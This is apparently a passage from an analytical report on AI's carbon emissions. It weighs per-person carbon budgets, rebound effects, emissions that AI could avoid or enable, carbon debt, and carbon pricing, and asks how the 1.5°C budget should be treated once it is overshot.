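The main reason to compare AI with a fixed limit is that efficiency figures can't show whether the industry's growth fits within the carbon budget. If each request takes a tenth of the electricity but people send twenty times as many, electricity use doubles. A company can then truthfully report a 90 percent cut in electricity per request while its emissions rise.

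### Efficiency and totals

For years, efficiency gains limited the growth of data centres' electricity use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* points out that computation in the world's data centres grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6 percent. Each unit of computation therefore took 84 percent less electricity (own arithmetic).

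This is unlikely to continue, according to the paper, because of the rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. Demand for video streaming levelled off because people have only so many hours to watch. But reasoning models give better results with more computation, so the paper identifies no natural point at which demand would stop growing. It argues that developers would reinvest even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency.

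Recent figures fit this argument. Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, yet data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint* (Turkay, Pehlivan and colleagues, 2026) models several ways AI could develop up to 2050. In all of them, energy per operation falls substantially, but AI's total electricity use rises about tenfold.

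Two parts of the paper's case are weaker. It argues that efficiency gains are nearing physical limits, but the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. It also treats demand as unlimited, though somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity. The central point doesn't depend on either claim, because the carbon budget limits total emissions.

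The IEA already publishes the industry's total, so anyone can see it growing, and a sceptic could reply that a per-person budget is unnecessary. But a rising total alone doesn't show how much is too much. A budget doesn't fully show it either until someone decides what share of it AI should get.

The limit also needs a clear date. In *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (2026), Vanderbauwhede applied life cycle assessment to growth scenarios from the IEA and McKinsey and found that the scenarios the AI industry promotes would raise emissions dramatically. His shorter version, *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, states that the worst case could consume the entire global CO2 budget "by 2040", but its summary uses "for 2040" instead.

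Using up the remaining 130 billion tonnes by the end of 2040 would take almost 9 billion tonnes a year, a fifth of world emissions (own arithmetic). The IEA's higher figure for all data centres in 2035 is 0.5 billion tonnes. A pathway's allowance for the single year 2040 would be much smaller, so "for 2040" is the more plausible reading.

### Unequal use

Measuring each person's emissions against the same share also shows differences between users that don't appear in industry totals. By the estimates in the previous section, a programmer who uses agents as heavily as Hausfather emits about as much through AI use as 340 people who each send 20 chat prompts a day.

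There is little evidence on how common such heavy users are, because companies that publish any figures give only a median or an average. To show how unequal use is, they would have to publish something like the share of electricity that goes to the heaviest 1 percent of accounts.

Other inequalities don't show up in a carbon footprint. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes an industry that relies on insecure data work concentrated in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones capture the value. A life cycle assessment can count the emissions from mining and manufacturing, but not the low pay. The yardstick can in principle reveal unequal use, but so far it has only shown that individual users can differ enormously.

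### What users decide and what companies decide

A user decides whether to use AI, how often and for what, while the company decides which model to run, how much reasoning it does, where to put the data centre and what power to buy. Both sets of decisions affect the emissions, but a personal footprint attributes all of the emissions to the user.

Gilbert thinks it makes little sense to discourage people from using chatbots for environmental reasons, and suggests that they insulate their homes instead. He estimates that individuals' use of language models may be as little as 3 percent of all AI use, and that AI uses 14 percent of data-centre energy. If the 3 percent applies to energy, individual use would be about 0.4 percent of data-centre energy (own arithmetic). The 14 percent is out of date, since the IEA's figures imply that AI centres now use about 35 percent of data-centre electricity,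 but this would raise individual use to only about 1 percent.

He is more concerned about training. Developers are racing each other and believe they don't have time to save energy, although they could cut the electricity used for training by two thirds. He wants governments to consider requiring companies to disclose their electricity use and its sources.

Chatbot users have even less control over how the electricity is generated. A column published by the Japanese research institute RIETI reports that emissions per person from power generation rose in parts of the United States with more AI use. Power plants in those areas switched from renewable to non-renewable sources.

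Critics of personal carbon footprints object more broadly that such figures direct attention to private habits when laws and investment could cut emissions far more. Dividing emissions by the number of users can also make a company look better than it should, as with Masley's figures for GPT-4. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*. They write that a single prompt may have a negligible effect, but cite a forecast that the energy use of AI data centres will more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030. They doubt that companies will voluntarily limit how many prompts people send.

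The calculation doesn't determine who is responsible for emissions, and an analyst can apply it just as easily to a company or a data centre. Users also have some influence, since the type of use affects their footprint more than the electricity grid does.

Gilbert is right about ordinary chat, because giving it up would save almost no carbon. His argument is weaker for agents, which can use a large part of a person's budget, although an employer may choose the tools and the workload. His argument is not an objection to using the yardstick for a company's total emissions.

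### Emissions that AI could avoid

A footprint includes AI's emissions but not its benefits, some of which are economic. The IMF's *Power Hungry* (2025) used a model of the world economy to study the growth of data centres up to 2030. In the model, this growth raises global emissions by 1.2 percent under current policies if renewable energy and transmission lines expand slowly. BusinessWorld's *Economic output gains from AI likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF* quotes the IMF's conclusion that the social cost of these emissions is "minor compared with the expected economic gains from AI".

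Economic gains may be a good reason to emit a tonne of CO2, but they don't make the carbon budget larger. They are an argument for giving AI a bigger share, which leaves less for other activities. Only avoided emissions can offset AI's use of the budget in the same unit, tonnes of CO2.

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025), from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, gives the most optimistic detailed estimate of avoided emissions. It estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035 in three sectors: power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles.

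Stern and colleagues assume that people adopt a new technology along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. How widely it spreads depends on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is. They rated each of these on a five-step scale, which gives 125 possible combinations, and linked each combination to a market share using data on how similar technologies had spread. Then they estimated how AI would change the ratings by 2035 and compared the result with a future without those changes. For power and vehicles, they also estimated how much more efficiently people would use the technology with AI.

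| Sector | What AI is assumed to do | Annual cut by 2035, billion tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Better forecasting and grid management raise the output of solar and wind plants by up to 20 percent | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy, ambitious case | Alternative proteins reach 18–33 percent of the market instead of 8–14 percent | 0.9–1.6 |
| Meat and dairy, highly ambitious case | Alternative proteins reach 27–50 percent | 1.7–3.0 |
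| Light road vehicles | People share more trips and buy more electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

The often-quoted 5.4 billion tonnes is the sum of the highest figures (1.8, 3.0 and 0.6). It requires alternative proteins to take half the meat and dairy market within a decade. Without the highly ambitious case, the maximum would be 4.0 billion tonnes (own arithmetic).

The estimate shrinks further when measured against a CO2 budget, because much of the saving from meat and dairy would be in methane and nitrous oxide, which don't count against the budget directly. Power and vehicles, where nearly all the savings are CO2, account for 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes (this report's calculation). That is still more than the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes that Stern and colleagues expect all data centres to emit.

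These are potential savings from ambitious use of AI, and nobody has measured them. Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects and any use of AI in high-emission industries. They relied on expert opinion to decide which of the three conditions matters most in each sector, and their data are not public. Other estimates are lower. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* cites an IEA figure of 1.4 billion tonnes by 2035.

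Claims by companies have even less support. For the campaign report *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), Joshi checked the sources of prominent claims about AI's climate benefits. Only 26 percent of the claims cited published academic research, and 36 percent cited nothing. Most concerned older, narrower forms of AI, such as systems that classify images. He found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

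A system that forecasts wind power needs little computation, so people could probably have much of AI's emissions savings without most of the new data centres. An assessment that treats AI as a single technology counts the savings from wind forecasts as savings from chatbots too.

### Emissions that AI enables

AI can also help people emit more. It can analyse seismic data to find oil, plan wells and predict equipment failures, all of which makes fossil fuels cheaper to produce. Campaigners call the resulting pollution "enabled emissions". *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) cites a 2019 partnership that Microsoft and ExxonMobil said could raise Exxon's output by as much as 50,000 barrels a day. Burning that much oil would emit about 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year (own arithmetic, at 0.43 tonnes a barrel).

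World emissions would rise by less than that if the extra oil replaced oil from elsewhere, so estimating the net effect takes a model of the whole economy. A study published in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026 used one. It found that AI would add 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year when both fossil fuel and renewable energy companies use it, according to the campaign group Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*.

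Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees who now campaign on this issue, wrote the study with the independent researcher Nathan Geldner and the economist Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University. They collected evidence on how much AI raises productivity in each industry and entered the gains into the model, which calculated how prices, demand and investment would respond.

Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that across 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI gave fossil fuel producers no productivity gain. The news summary *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* adds that each 1 percent gain in fossil fuel productivity would need a 4 to 5 percent gain in renewables to keep emissions level. Oil companies can apply AI to existing fields at once, while renewable energy companies first have to build plants,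 power lines and storage. Fossil fuels also supply more than 80 percent of the world's primary energy, so a small improvement there affects far more energy than the same improvement in renewables.

Public Citizen also reports the widely repeated finding that enabled emissions are 3.3 to 13.3 times those of data centres. This ratio counts only the effect of fossil fuel productivity, which the study puts at 0.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes. After subtracting what AI saves through renewables, the net increase is 2.6 to 10 times the IEA's figure of 180 million tonnes for data centres (own arithmetic).

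TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) stresses that these are modelled effects, not measured emissions. The model also leaves out possible breakthroughs, such as fusion or long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised on the study, told Axios he didn't know how anyone could model those.

| | Stern and colleagues | Study of enabled emissions |
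|---|---|---|
| Annual effect | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes less by 2035 | 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes more |
| Gases | All greenhouse gases | CO2 only |
| Method | Adoption curves for three sectors | Model of the world economy |
| Effect of lower prices on demand | Left out | Included |
| AI in fossil fuel production | Left out | Included |

The two results can't simply be added together. They differ even on clean power, where the two studies overlap. Stern and colleagues expect AI to save 1.8 billion tonnes in this area, while the gap between the fossil fuel effect and the net result in the other study suggests savings of only about 0.1 to 0.6 billion tonnes (own arithmetic). A likely reason is that people use more energy when it is cheaper, so additional wind power doesn't replace an equal amount of coal power.

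Economic growth from AI could have a larger effect than either study estimates. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) reports that in the climate simulator En-ROADS, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6°C if AI eventually makes the world economy 25 percent larger. At a TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, the extra 0.3°C corresponds to about 670 billion tonnes, or five times the remaining budget (own arithmetic, ignoring other gases). The economic gains that the IMF weighs against the cost of emissions could therefore be AI's largest source of emissions.

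In En-ROADS, AI's own emissions cause roughly 0.1°C of warming by 2100. This looks high, because that much warming would take about 220 billion tonnes of CO2, or 3 billion a year for 75 years, while the IEA expects all data centres to emit 0.35 billion a year by 2035 (own arithmetic).

None of these indirect effects belongs in the footprint that analysts divide by a person's budget. If an AI system cuts an office's heating emissions by 10 tonnes, the office's footprint falls by 10 tonnes. If the AI company also subtracts 10 tonnes from its own footprint, the two footprints together fall by 20 tonnes, although emissions fell by only 10. Enabled emissions would also be counted twice, because they already appear in the footprints of the drivers and power stations that burn the fuel.

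The objection that the yardstick ignores AI's benefits is correct, but subtracting them from AI's footprint would be a mistake because the yardstick measures how much of the budget AI itself uses. Deciding whether to build a data centre or sell software to an oil company requires a separate estimate of how doing so would change world emissions.

### Carbon debt

Even if AI eventually saves as much carbon as its supporters hope, most of the savings will come after AI's own emissions. The June 2026 paper *Rapid artificial intelligence deployment increases near-term pressure on global carbon budgets* examined this delay. It compared several speeds of deployment, added up the emissions, and looked for the point at which delayed savings begin to make up for them (*Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*). AI could add almost 3 billion tonnes of CO2 before its savings begin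 to outweigh its emissions, according to Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026).

The debt in any year is AI's total emissions so far minus its total savings so far. In this invented example, AI emits 0.3 billion tonnes every year, while its savings start at zero and grow by 0.05 billion tonnes a year.

| Year | Emissions that year | Savings that year | Debt at the end of the year |
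|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |

The debt stops growing in year 7, when annual savings catch up with annual emissions, but it isn't cleared until year 13. In year 7, a company could correctly announce that its AI saves as much as it emits that year, even though its debt would be at its peak.

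A peak of 3 billion tonnes would be 2.3 percent of the 130 billion tonnes left in the 1.5°C carbon budget at the start of 2026, or 25 days of world emissions at the 2026 rate. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, it would be 366 kg each, about seven months of a 626 kg annual budget (own arithmetic).

Later savings can cancel this debt in budget terms, because warming follows the total amount of CO2 emitted. Emitting a tonne in 2026 and avoiding one in 2038 leaves the total unchanged. But the savings have to be real and arrive in time. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) projects that the world will use up the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2029. If year 1 in the example is 2026, the debt will be close to its peak in 2029. Savings in the 2030s could still reduce how far warming exceeds 1.5°C, but would come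 too late to keep the world within the budget.

AI's emissions become harder to offset through energy savings as electricity gets cleaner. Saving a kilowatt-hour on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour avoids 400 grams. On a grid that emits 50 grams, AI would have to save eight kilowatt-hours to avoid the same amount. Offsetting emissions from today's gas power therefore takes larger efficiency gains if those gains come later, when the grid is cleaner. If a coal plant would have closed anyway, making it more efficient avoids no emissions after the date it would have closed.

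Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also argue that the extra warming and damage would persist for decades to millennia, even if AI eventually prevented as many emissions as it had caused. They are right about the damage, since melted ice sheets and burned forests wouldn't return once the emissions were offset. The claim about warming is harder to reconcile with the near-linear relation between temperature and total CO2, which implies that most of the extra warming would disappear at that point. Cumulative net emissions that peaked at 3 billion tonnes would add a little over a thousandth of a degree at the peak (own arithmetic).

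The outcome depends much more on the indirect effects than on data centres. If the full 2.3 billion tonnes of annual CO2 savings from power and vehicles materialised, they would offset 3 billion tonnes in about 16 months. If AI instead added 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year on balance, that total would grow by 4.7 to 18 billion tonnes over ten years, or 4 to 14 percent of the remaining budget (own arithmetic). Because even the direction of the net effect is so uncertain, nobody should deduct savings from AI's footprint before they happen.

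### One activity among many

Nearly every large part of modern life exceeds the budget, including food and transport. A headline about AI's share of the budget can therefore make AI look uniquely harmful when the writer hasn't done the same calculation for anything else. Gilbert points out that the IEA expects data centres to account for less than 10 percent of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030. Industry, transport, appliances and air conditioning each contribute more.

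Comparisons with countries and other industries have the same weakness. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) reports that the 400 largest US data centres emit more in a year than Denmark. The comparison gives a sense of the scale of these emissions, but Denmark is a small country.

Joshi (2026) writes in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation. This is hard to reconcile with estimates from Allianz, which puts the 2025 footprint of all data centres at 286 million tonnes, including manufacturing and construction, and attributes 43 to 60 million tonnes to AI. International flights emit more than 500 million tonnes a year. Joshi's forecast that AI will overtake aviation if it keeps growing unchecked is more plausible.

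The best reason to pay special attention to AI is its growth. Companies are choosing sites and power supplies now, and a gas plant can run for decades. Atkin mentions a deal between Microsoft and Chevron for a large gas plant in Texas that will supply data centres. Such a plant is easier to prevent than to close early, whereas most of the cars and boilers that will emit CO2 next year already exist.

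The per-person budget isn't needed to rank activities, because dividing every footprint by the same 626 kg leaves their order unchanged. Someone deciding what to cut first can compare the kilograms directly. The budget instead shows how large the overall reduction must be. The objection is therefore fair when a figure for AI appears alone, but not when figures for food, travel and heating appear beside it.

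### A carbon price instead

Governments could also act on emissions directly and let people decide what to use electricity for. Under a carbon price, whoever emits a tonne of CO2 pays for it, whether the electricity runs a chatbot or a tumble dryer, so nobody has to judge which use deserves a share of the carbon budget.

At an illustrative carbon price of $100 a tonne, someone who sends 20 prompts a day would pay about 9 cents a year. Couch's use of coding agents would cost an extra $13 a year, on top of roughly $4,400 at Anthropic's prices. Neither amount would change anyone's habits. But the operator of a 500-megawatt data centre would pay $175 million a year if it ran on gas power and $13 million if it ran on Norway's grid (own arithmetic). The carbon price would mainly affect where companies build and what power they buy, which users can't decide.

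At present, little makes companies pay for the harm. The website AI World cites a 2026 working paper by Muller, which estimates that emissions and air pollution from US data centres cause about $25 billion in damage a year. Developers who don't pay for that damage have little reason to slow down. Kunkel and colleagues consider existing carbon prices too low to change how companies develop and use AI, and warn that companies could move their computing to regions without a carbon price. They want countries that tax the carbon in imported goods to extend those charges to hardware and digital services.

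The study of enabled emissions also tested carbon prices. AI still added about 0.7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year at $80 a tonne, and about 0.1 billion at $308. A moderate price would therefore not cancel the advantage AI gives to fossil fuel producers. These figures cover only AI's effect on emissions at each price, though, and a high price would also cut emissions throughout the economy.

A clean-power rule would require data centres to run on low-carbon electricity. LAist reports that the international climate talks in November 2026 produced a pledge on clean AI. Clean-power rules work only if they add low-carbon electricity to the grid. MIT Sloan describes a company that claimed to supply a new data centre entirely with carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant produced no more than before, so other customers had to get their electricity from elsewhere on the grid, where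 coal and gas supply almost 60 percent of the power. Total emissions rose, although the company's accounts didn't include the increase.

As policy, a high carbon price is better than asking people to compare their chatbot use with a budget, because it covers every emitter and every use. But it doesn't guarantee any particular level of total emissions, because companies will pay and keep emitting if demand for AI is strong enough. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* discusses caps as an alternative, including limits on the energy available to data centres and "compute budgets" for people and institutions. A cap does guarantee the total, as long as governments enforce it. A cap on data centres alone could stop useful computing even when emissions could be cut more cheaply elsewhere, so an economy-wide cap on emissions makes more sense.

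To set such a cap, or a price high enough to have the same effect, governments need to know how much CO2 the world can still emit, which is the global carbon budget. Pricing can therefore replace the per-person comparison as a guide to behaviour, but it still depends on the global budget.

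## What the budget means once 1.5°C is exceeded

As the annual per-person budget approaches zero, any activity's share of it grows without limit, even if the activity's emissions never change.

The table shows this for an activity that emits 100 kg of CO2 a year, using equal shares of the budget for a 50 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C. The 2028 row is based on the 130 billion tonnes left at the start of 2026, minus two years of emissions at 43.3 billion tonnes a year, the Global Carbon Project's projection for 2026. The 626 kg figure comes from Istrate and colleagues, and the other figures are this report's own calculations using UN population projections.

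| Counted from the start of | World total, billion tonnes | Annual budget if it lasts to 2100 | Share taken by 100 kg | Annual budget if it lasts to 2050 | Share taken by 100 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 500 | 626 kg | 16% | about 1,800 kg | 6% |
| 2026 | 130 | about 175 kg | 57% | about 575 kg | 17% |
| 2028 | 43 | about 61 kg | 165% | about 207 kg | 48% |

With the budget spread to 2100, the share grows three and a half times in six years and then almost triples in the next two. At the start of 2029, 0.1 billion tonnes would be left, or 0.14 kg per person per year, and the activity would use about 700 times that budget. The 700 figure is meaningless because the calculation starts from 130 billion tonnes, which is rounded to the nearest 10 billion.

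The activity's share of the budget becomes unreliable before the budget runs out. In 2028, revising the estimate of past warming by a hundredth of a degree would change the remaining budget by 22 billion tonnes, or half. The activity's share would go from 165 percent to 109 percent if the estimate were revised down, or to 338 percent if it were revised up (own arithmetic).

Once the budget is negative, the fraction gives absurd results. If emissions continued at the same rate, the annual budget would be about minus 62 kg in 2030 and minus 190 kg in 2032, so the activity's share would go from minus 162 to minus 53 percent. The activity would therefore look smaller as the world went further past its limit.

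The date when the budget runs out depends on the chosen odds of staying within 1.5°C. The budget for an 83 percent chance has already run out. At the current rate of emissions, the budget for a 67 percent chance will last until late 2027 and the budget for a 50 percent chance until the end of 2028.

### The 2026 assessments

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *The point of return*, the latest of its yearly reports on the gap between climate pledges and climate goals. It concludes that exceeding 1.5°C is "imminent and unavoidable" (quoted in Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, 2026). UNEP had reached the same conclusion in September, in a separate report on overshoot. That was the first time it had described staying below 1.5°C as impossible rather than unlikely, according to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5°C and must now remove carbon*.

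Calling it "unavoidable" that warming will exceed 1.5°C is a judgement about what societies can do, since part of the budget is left. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that UNEP found one pathway within the budget, in which CO2 emissions fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. No government plans anything close to that. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who co-wrote the October report, explains that its new pathways had to fit current trends and planned projects for solar, wind and nuclear power and for CO2 storage.

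The lowest pathway that UNEP still considers possible has a 66 percent chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, and about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. It requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels by 18 percent by 2030, 45 percent by 2035 and 69 percent by 2040, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If governments fully carried out their current pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 percent by 2035.

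The research group Climate Action Tracker reached similar conclusions a month later in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). It projects that long-term warming will cross 1.5°C around 2030 and reach 2.7°C in 2100 under current policies, or 1.9°C even if every announced target is fully met. UNEP's projections for the same two scenarios are slightly higher, at 2.8°C and 2.1°C, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026).

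The two organisations differ more on where warming should end up. Climate Action Tracker wants it to peak at around 1.7°C in the 2040s and fall below 1.5°C by 2100, ideally to 1.2–1.3°C. Cooling the planet from 1.5°C to 1.2–1.3°C through CO2 removal alone would require removing another 440 to 670 billion tonnes (own arithmetic from TCRE). Either way, the world would be above 1.5°C for a long time, and a scientist quoted in PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says* expects "many, many decades".

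### A budget for 1.7 or 2°C

The simplest replacement for the 1.5°C budget is the budget for a higher limit. The method that gives 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C gives 500 billion tonnes from 2026 for an even chance of staying within 1.7°C, and 1,050 billion for 2°C. The table divides these totals equally among people up to 2100. The amounts for 2020 come from Istrate and colleagues, and the others are this report's own calculations. The percentages show how much of each amount an activity that emits 100 kg a year would use.

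| Limit, 50 percent chance | From 2020 | From 2026 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 626 kg (16%) | about 175 kg (57%) | about 61 kg (165%) |
| 1.7°C | 1,064 kg (9%) | about 680 kg (15%) | about 580 kg (17%) |
| 2°C | 1,689 kg (6%) | about 1,430 kg (7%) | about 1,350 kg (7%) |

For a 67 percent chance, the 2026 amounts are about 530 kg for 1.7°C and 1,170 kg for 2°C.

These budgets give stable results again, and 1.7°C is close to the lowest peak that UNEP considers possible. But switching limits hides the 250 billion tonnes the world has emitted since 2020. The budget left for 1.7°C in 2026 is 500 billion tonnes, the same as the IPCC gave for 1.5°C in 2020, so an analyst who changes the limit gets almost the same share as six years earlier.

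UNEP's own benchmark shows the same effect. The gap in 2035 between pledges and the lowest 1.5°C pathway is now 16 billion tonnes of CO2e, but it would have been 25 billion against the pathway in the previous year's report. Rogelj stresses that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress, because it results only from using a pathway with higher 2035 emissions.

Pelz, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Using net-zero carbon debt to track climate overshoot responsibility*, reject a higher limit as unfair, arguing that it would harm vulnerable people most and make irreversible damage more likely. A higher limit also only postpones the problem. At the 2026 rate, the 1.7°C budget would run out in 2037 (own arithmetic), and analysts would then have to change the limit again or divide by a budget of zero.

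### A yearly amount from a pathway back to 1.5°C

Another option is the amount the average person would emit each year on UNEP's lowest pathway. The table's figures come from applying that pathway's cuts to the 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2e that the world emitted in 2025 (own arithmetic).

| Year | World emissions, billion tonnes of CO2e | People, billions | Amount per person | Share taken by 100 kg |
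|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 58.4 | 8.2 | 7.1 tonnes | 1.4% |
| 2030 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 5.6 tonnes | 1.8% |
| 2035 | 32.1 | 8.9 | 3.6 tonnes | 2.8% |
| 2040 | 18.1 | 9.2 | 2.0 tonnes | 5.1% |

This measure gets stricter on a known schedule and stays usable until about 2050, when net CO2 emissions have to reach zero. The amounts are already slightly too high, because the pathway assumes CO2 cuts from 2025, but emissions rose in 2026.

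The pathway back to 1.5°C allows far more emissions than any 1.5°C budget because it relies on removing CO2 later. If CO2 fell in step with the other gases and reached zero in 2050, people would emit about 500 billion tonnes from 2026 on, 370 billion more than the 1.5°C budget allows (own arithmetic). UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2, which is close to that excess.

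If nearly all of that removal took place after 2050, each person alive then would have to remove about 630 kg a year until 2100 (own arithmetic). By coincidence, this is almost exactly what each person could have emitted under the 2020 budget. Someone who stays within 5.6 tonnes in 2030 is on the pathway only if later generations carry out this removal.

### Net-zero carbon debt

Pelz and colleagues make this borrowing explicit and assign it to the regions responsible. Their net-zero carbon debt is the amount by which a region is expected to exceed its fair share of the budget by the time it reaches net zero. (AI carbon debt is a different measure, which compares AI's emissions with the savings it brings.)

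The calculation of a region's carbon debt starts with a global total, which is all CO2 from fossil fuels and industry since 1990 plus the remaining budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That remaining budget was 247 billion tonnes at the start of 2023. The count begins in 1990 because the IPCC published its first report that year, so governments could no longer claim ignorance. Each region gets a share of the total in proportion to its share of the world's population from 1990 to 2050. The next step is to subtract what the region has emitted and what it will probably emit before net zero. If the result is negative, the region has a debt, and dividing that debt among people and years gives the amount of CO2 each person would have to remove annually.

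The table follows these steps for an invented region of 100 million people.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fair share since 1990 | 15 billion tonnes |
| Less emissions so far | 20 billion tonnes |
| Less expected emissions until net zero | 10 billion tonnes |
| Net-zero carbon debt | 15 billion tonnes |
| Divided among 100 million people over 75 years | 2 tonnes per person per year |

Pelz and colleagues applied the method to ten world regions and many published scenarios. In the median scenario with net zero in 2050, North America has a debt of 201 billion tonnes and Eastern Asia 101 billion. Six regions, including Europe and the Middle East, end up in debt however early they reach net zero. Latin America and the developing Pacific end up in debt only if they reach net zero in 2050 or later. Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia stay in credit throughout. The grouping was the same under every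 rule they tried for dividing the budget.

The paper also calculates how much CO2 each person would have to remove per year from 2025 to 2100, both if governments kept all their pledges and if current policies continued.

| Region | All pledges kept | Current policies |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 7.7 tonnes | 14 tonnes |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.3 tonnes | 18.2 tonnes |
| Developed Asia-Pacific | 5.1 tonnes | 7.3 tonnes |
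| Eastern Asia | 2.7 tonnes | 6.5 tonnes |
| Europe | 2.5 tonnes | 4.3 tonnes |
| Southern Asia | 0 | 2.3 tonnes |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0 | 1.8 tonnes |

People in the developed Asia-Pacific region emitted 9.5 tonnes each in 2022. To clear their carbon debt within the region, they would have to remove 5.1 tonnes each instead. Today's children would have to do much of this work, and they will also live through more of the warming. Even if countries keep all their climate pledges, someone born there in 2020 faces about 50 percent more extreme heatwaves over their lifetime than they would in a 1.5°C world, twice the increase for someone born in 1980.

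Undoing excess emissions tonne for tonne works only if removing a tonne of CO2 cools the planet as much as emitting one warmed it. Pelz and colleagues tested this with a simple climate model and found that it roughly holds in the long term, with an uncertainty of 25 percent either way. Reversing the warming from 100 kg of emissions might therefore require removing between 75 and 125 kg, and the CO2 has to stay out of the air permanently. They tested only scenarios with little or no overshoot, so cooling may match warming less closely for the larger overshoot that UNEP now expects.

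The debts also leave out CO2 from deforestation, although the remaining budget has to cover it. The total debt is therefore larger than these figures as long as forests keep shrinking.

### Is the measure obsolete?

UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), from the UN's information office for Western Europe, carries the headline that the 1.5°C goal is "no longer viable". If so, measuring activities against it seems pointless. Once the budget is gone, hospitals and chatbots alike fail the test, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

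Declaring the per-person budget obsolete once 1.5°C is exceeded would reward faster emissions, because the limit would stop applying sooner. A tonne emitted after that point also causes about as much warming as one emitted before it. UNEP's director, quoted by Eos, writes that the goal "must now be approached from above". Anyone who still wants to reach it has to count each further tonne as one to remove later.

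Treating the excess as a debt keeps that count and avoids dividing by a budget that is shrinking to zero. An activity that emits 100 kg a year adds 100 kg a year to the debt, whatever the size of the remaining budget. The weakness of this approach is that the extra warming remains unless the excess CO2 is removed. Reversing each 0.1°C of overshoot would require removing about five years of current CO2 emissions, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), and UNEP considers it uncertain whether people can remove CO2 on that scale.

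Talk of repayment can also become an excuse to delay. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticised UNEP's September report for barely mentioning a phase-out of fossil fuels. Climate Action Tracker insists that removals must come on top of emissions cuts, not replace them.

The percentage of the budget is therefore becoming obsolete as a measure, but the tonnes emitted still matter. It is better to count them as a debt, as long as nobody treats the debt as permission to emit.

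### What this means for a new data centre

A 500-megawatt data centre emits 1.75 million tonnes of CO2 a year on gas power and 131,000 tonnes on Norway's grid. The table shows the result of each measure for both cases, assuming the site opens in 2028 and emits the same amount every year for 20 years (own calculations).

| Measure | Gas power | Norway's grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C budget from 2028 | 29 million people's budgets | 2.2 million |
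| 1.7°C budget from 2028 | 3.0 million | 230,000 |
| 2°C budget from 2028 | 1.3 million | 97,000 |
| UNEP's lowest pathway, 2030 | 310,000 people's amounts | 24,000 |
| UNEP's lowest pathway, 2040 | 890,000 | 67,000 |
| Debt after 20 years | 35 million tonnes to remove | 2.6 million tonnes |

If the 1.5°C budget is obsolete, the first row no longer applies and nothing automatically replaces it. A planning authority could still apply a higher limit or a national target, but it would have to defend that choice. The gas-powered site looks almost ten times better under the 1.7°C budget than under the 1.5°C budget, although its emissions are the same.

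If the excess is a debt, the developer has to show who will remove the 35 million tonnes, and how. At an illustrative price of $200 a tonne, removal would cost $350 million a year, or 8 cents per kilowatt-hour the site uses. On Norway's grid, it would cost 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour (own arithmetic).

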